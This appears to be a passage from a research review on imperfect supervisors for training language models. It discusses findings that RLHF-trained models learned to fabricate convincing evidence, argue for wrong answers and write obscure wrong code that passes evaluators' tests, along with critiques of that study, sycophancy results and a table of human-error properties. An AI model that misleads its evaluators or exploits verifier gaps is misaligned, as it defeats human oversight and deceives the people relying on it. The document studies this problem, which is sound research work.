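Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

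Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the question-answering experiment. The reward models never received the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The student received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The student therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could raise its reward mainly by learning to sound convincing.

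Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer student that reasoned before answering and giving both models the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they again withheld most of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other reward model.

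In their reply, printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend leaving out the passage as realistic, because people short of time cannot check long articles either. That fairly describes some human oversight, but the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary training. The question-answering result is better read as showing what happens when neither the student nor its supervisor has enough information.

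The coding result holds up better. The training cut off the descriptions of roughly a third of the problems and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The measurements of people also remain valid in all three cases, because the same kinds of evaluators accepted many more wrong outputs after training, whatever made those outputs more persuasive.

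The coding experiment is the most useful in this literature for building a weak supervisor, because its reward came from a fixed program with an obvious gap. The program's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. People's verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49, so at least in this experiment, a crude program made some of the same errors as human evaluators. A student trained against the program also became better at fooling people who had played no part in its training.

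People can also share a bias that isn't caused by limited time. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. A program could easily reproduce this bias by adding a bonus for agreement to an otherwise correct score. A student could probably exploit the bonus much as others exploited the trigger words of faulty verifiers.

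### Which human errors a program can reproduce

The table shows which of these properties of human error each of the four families of supervisor has. "Yes" means that the family has the property as usually built, and "partly" that it has something similar. "If added" means that the experimenter would have to add it, for example by using a pool of programs or changing a setting during labelling. Most entries follow from how the programs work. Only the last row is based on an experiment in which a program trained the student and people then judged the results.

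| Property of human error | Truncated search | Incomplete rules or limited view | Noisy oracle | Faulty verifier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common on hard or ambiguous items | Partly | Partly | If added | Partly | Wei and colleagues found that errors depend on the image. Searches fail on deep positions, but people also fail on shallow ones. |
| Several people make the same mistake | Yes | Yes | If added | Yes | In CIFAR-10N, three workers chose the same wrong label far more often than chance predicts. |
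| Individuals have their own tendencies | If added | If added | If added | If added | Gu and colleagues came slightly closer to human labels with a pool of networks than with flips. |
| One person gives different answers to the same question | If added | If added | Yes | If added | Ghafouri and colleagues found it in people. Dubois and colleagues reproduced over-optimisation with random flips. |
| Reliability changes during a session | If added | If added | If added | If added | *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* shows examples in people, but the effect on a student is unknown. |
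| Length, wording or format sways the verdict | No | Yes | If added | Yes | Dubois and colleagues measured a preference for length and lists in people and in simulated annotators. |
| The student learns to produce outputs that cause the error | If it grades the student's moves | If it grades the student's outputs | No, if errors are random | Yes | Wen and colleagues trained a student against two simple tests, and people then accepted more of its wrong programs. |
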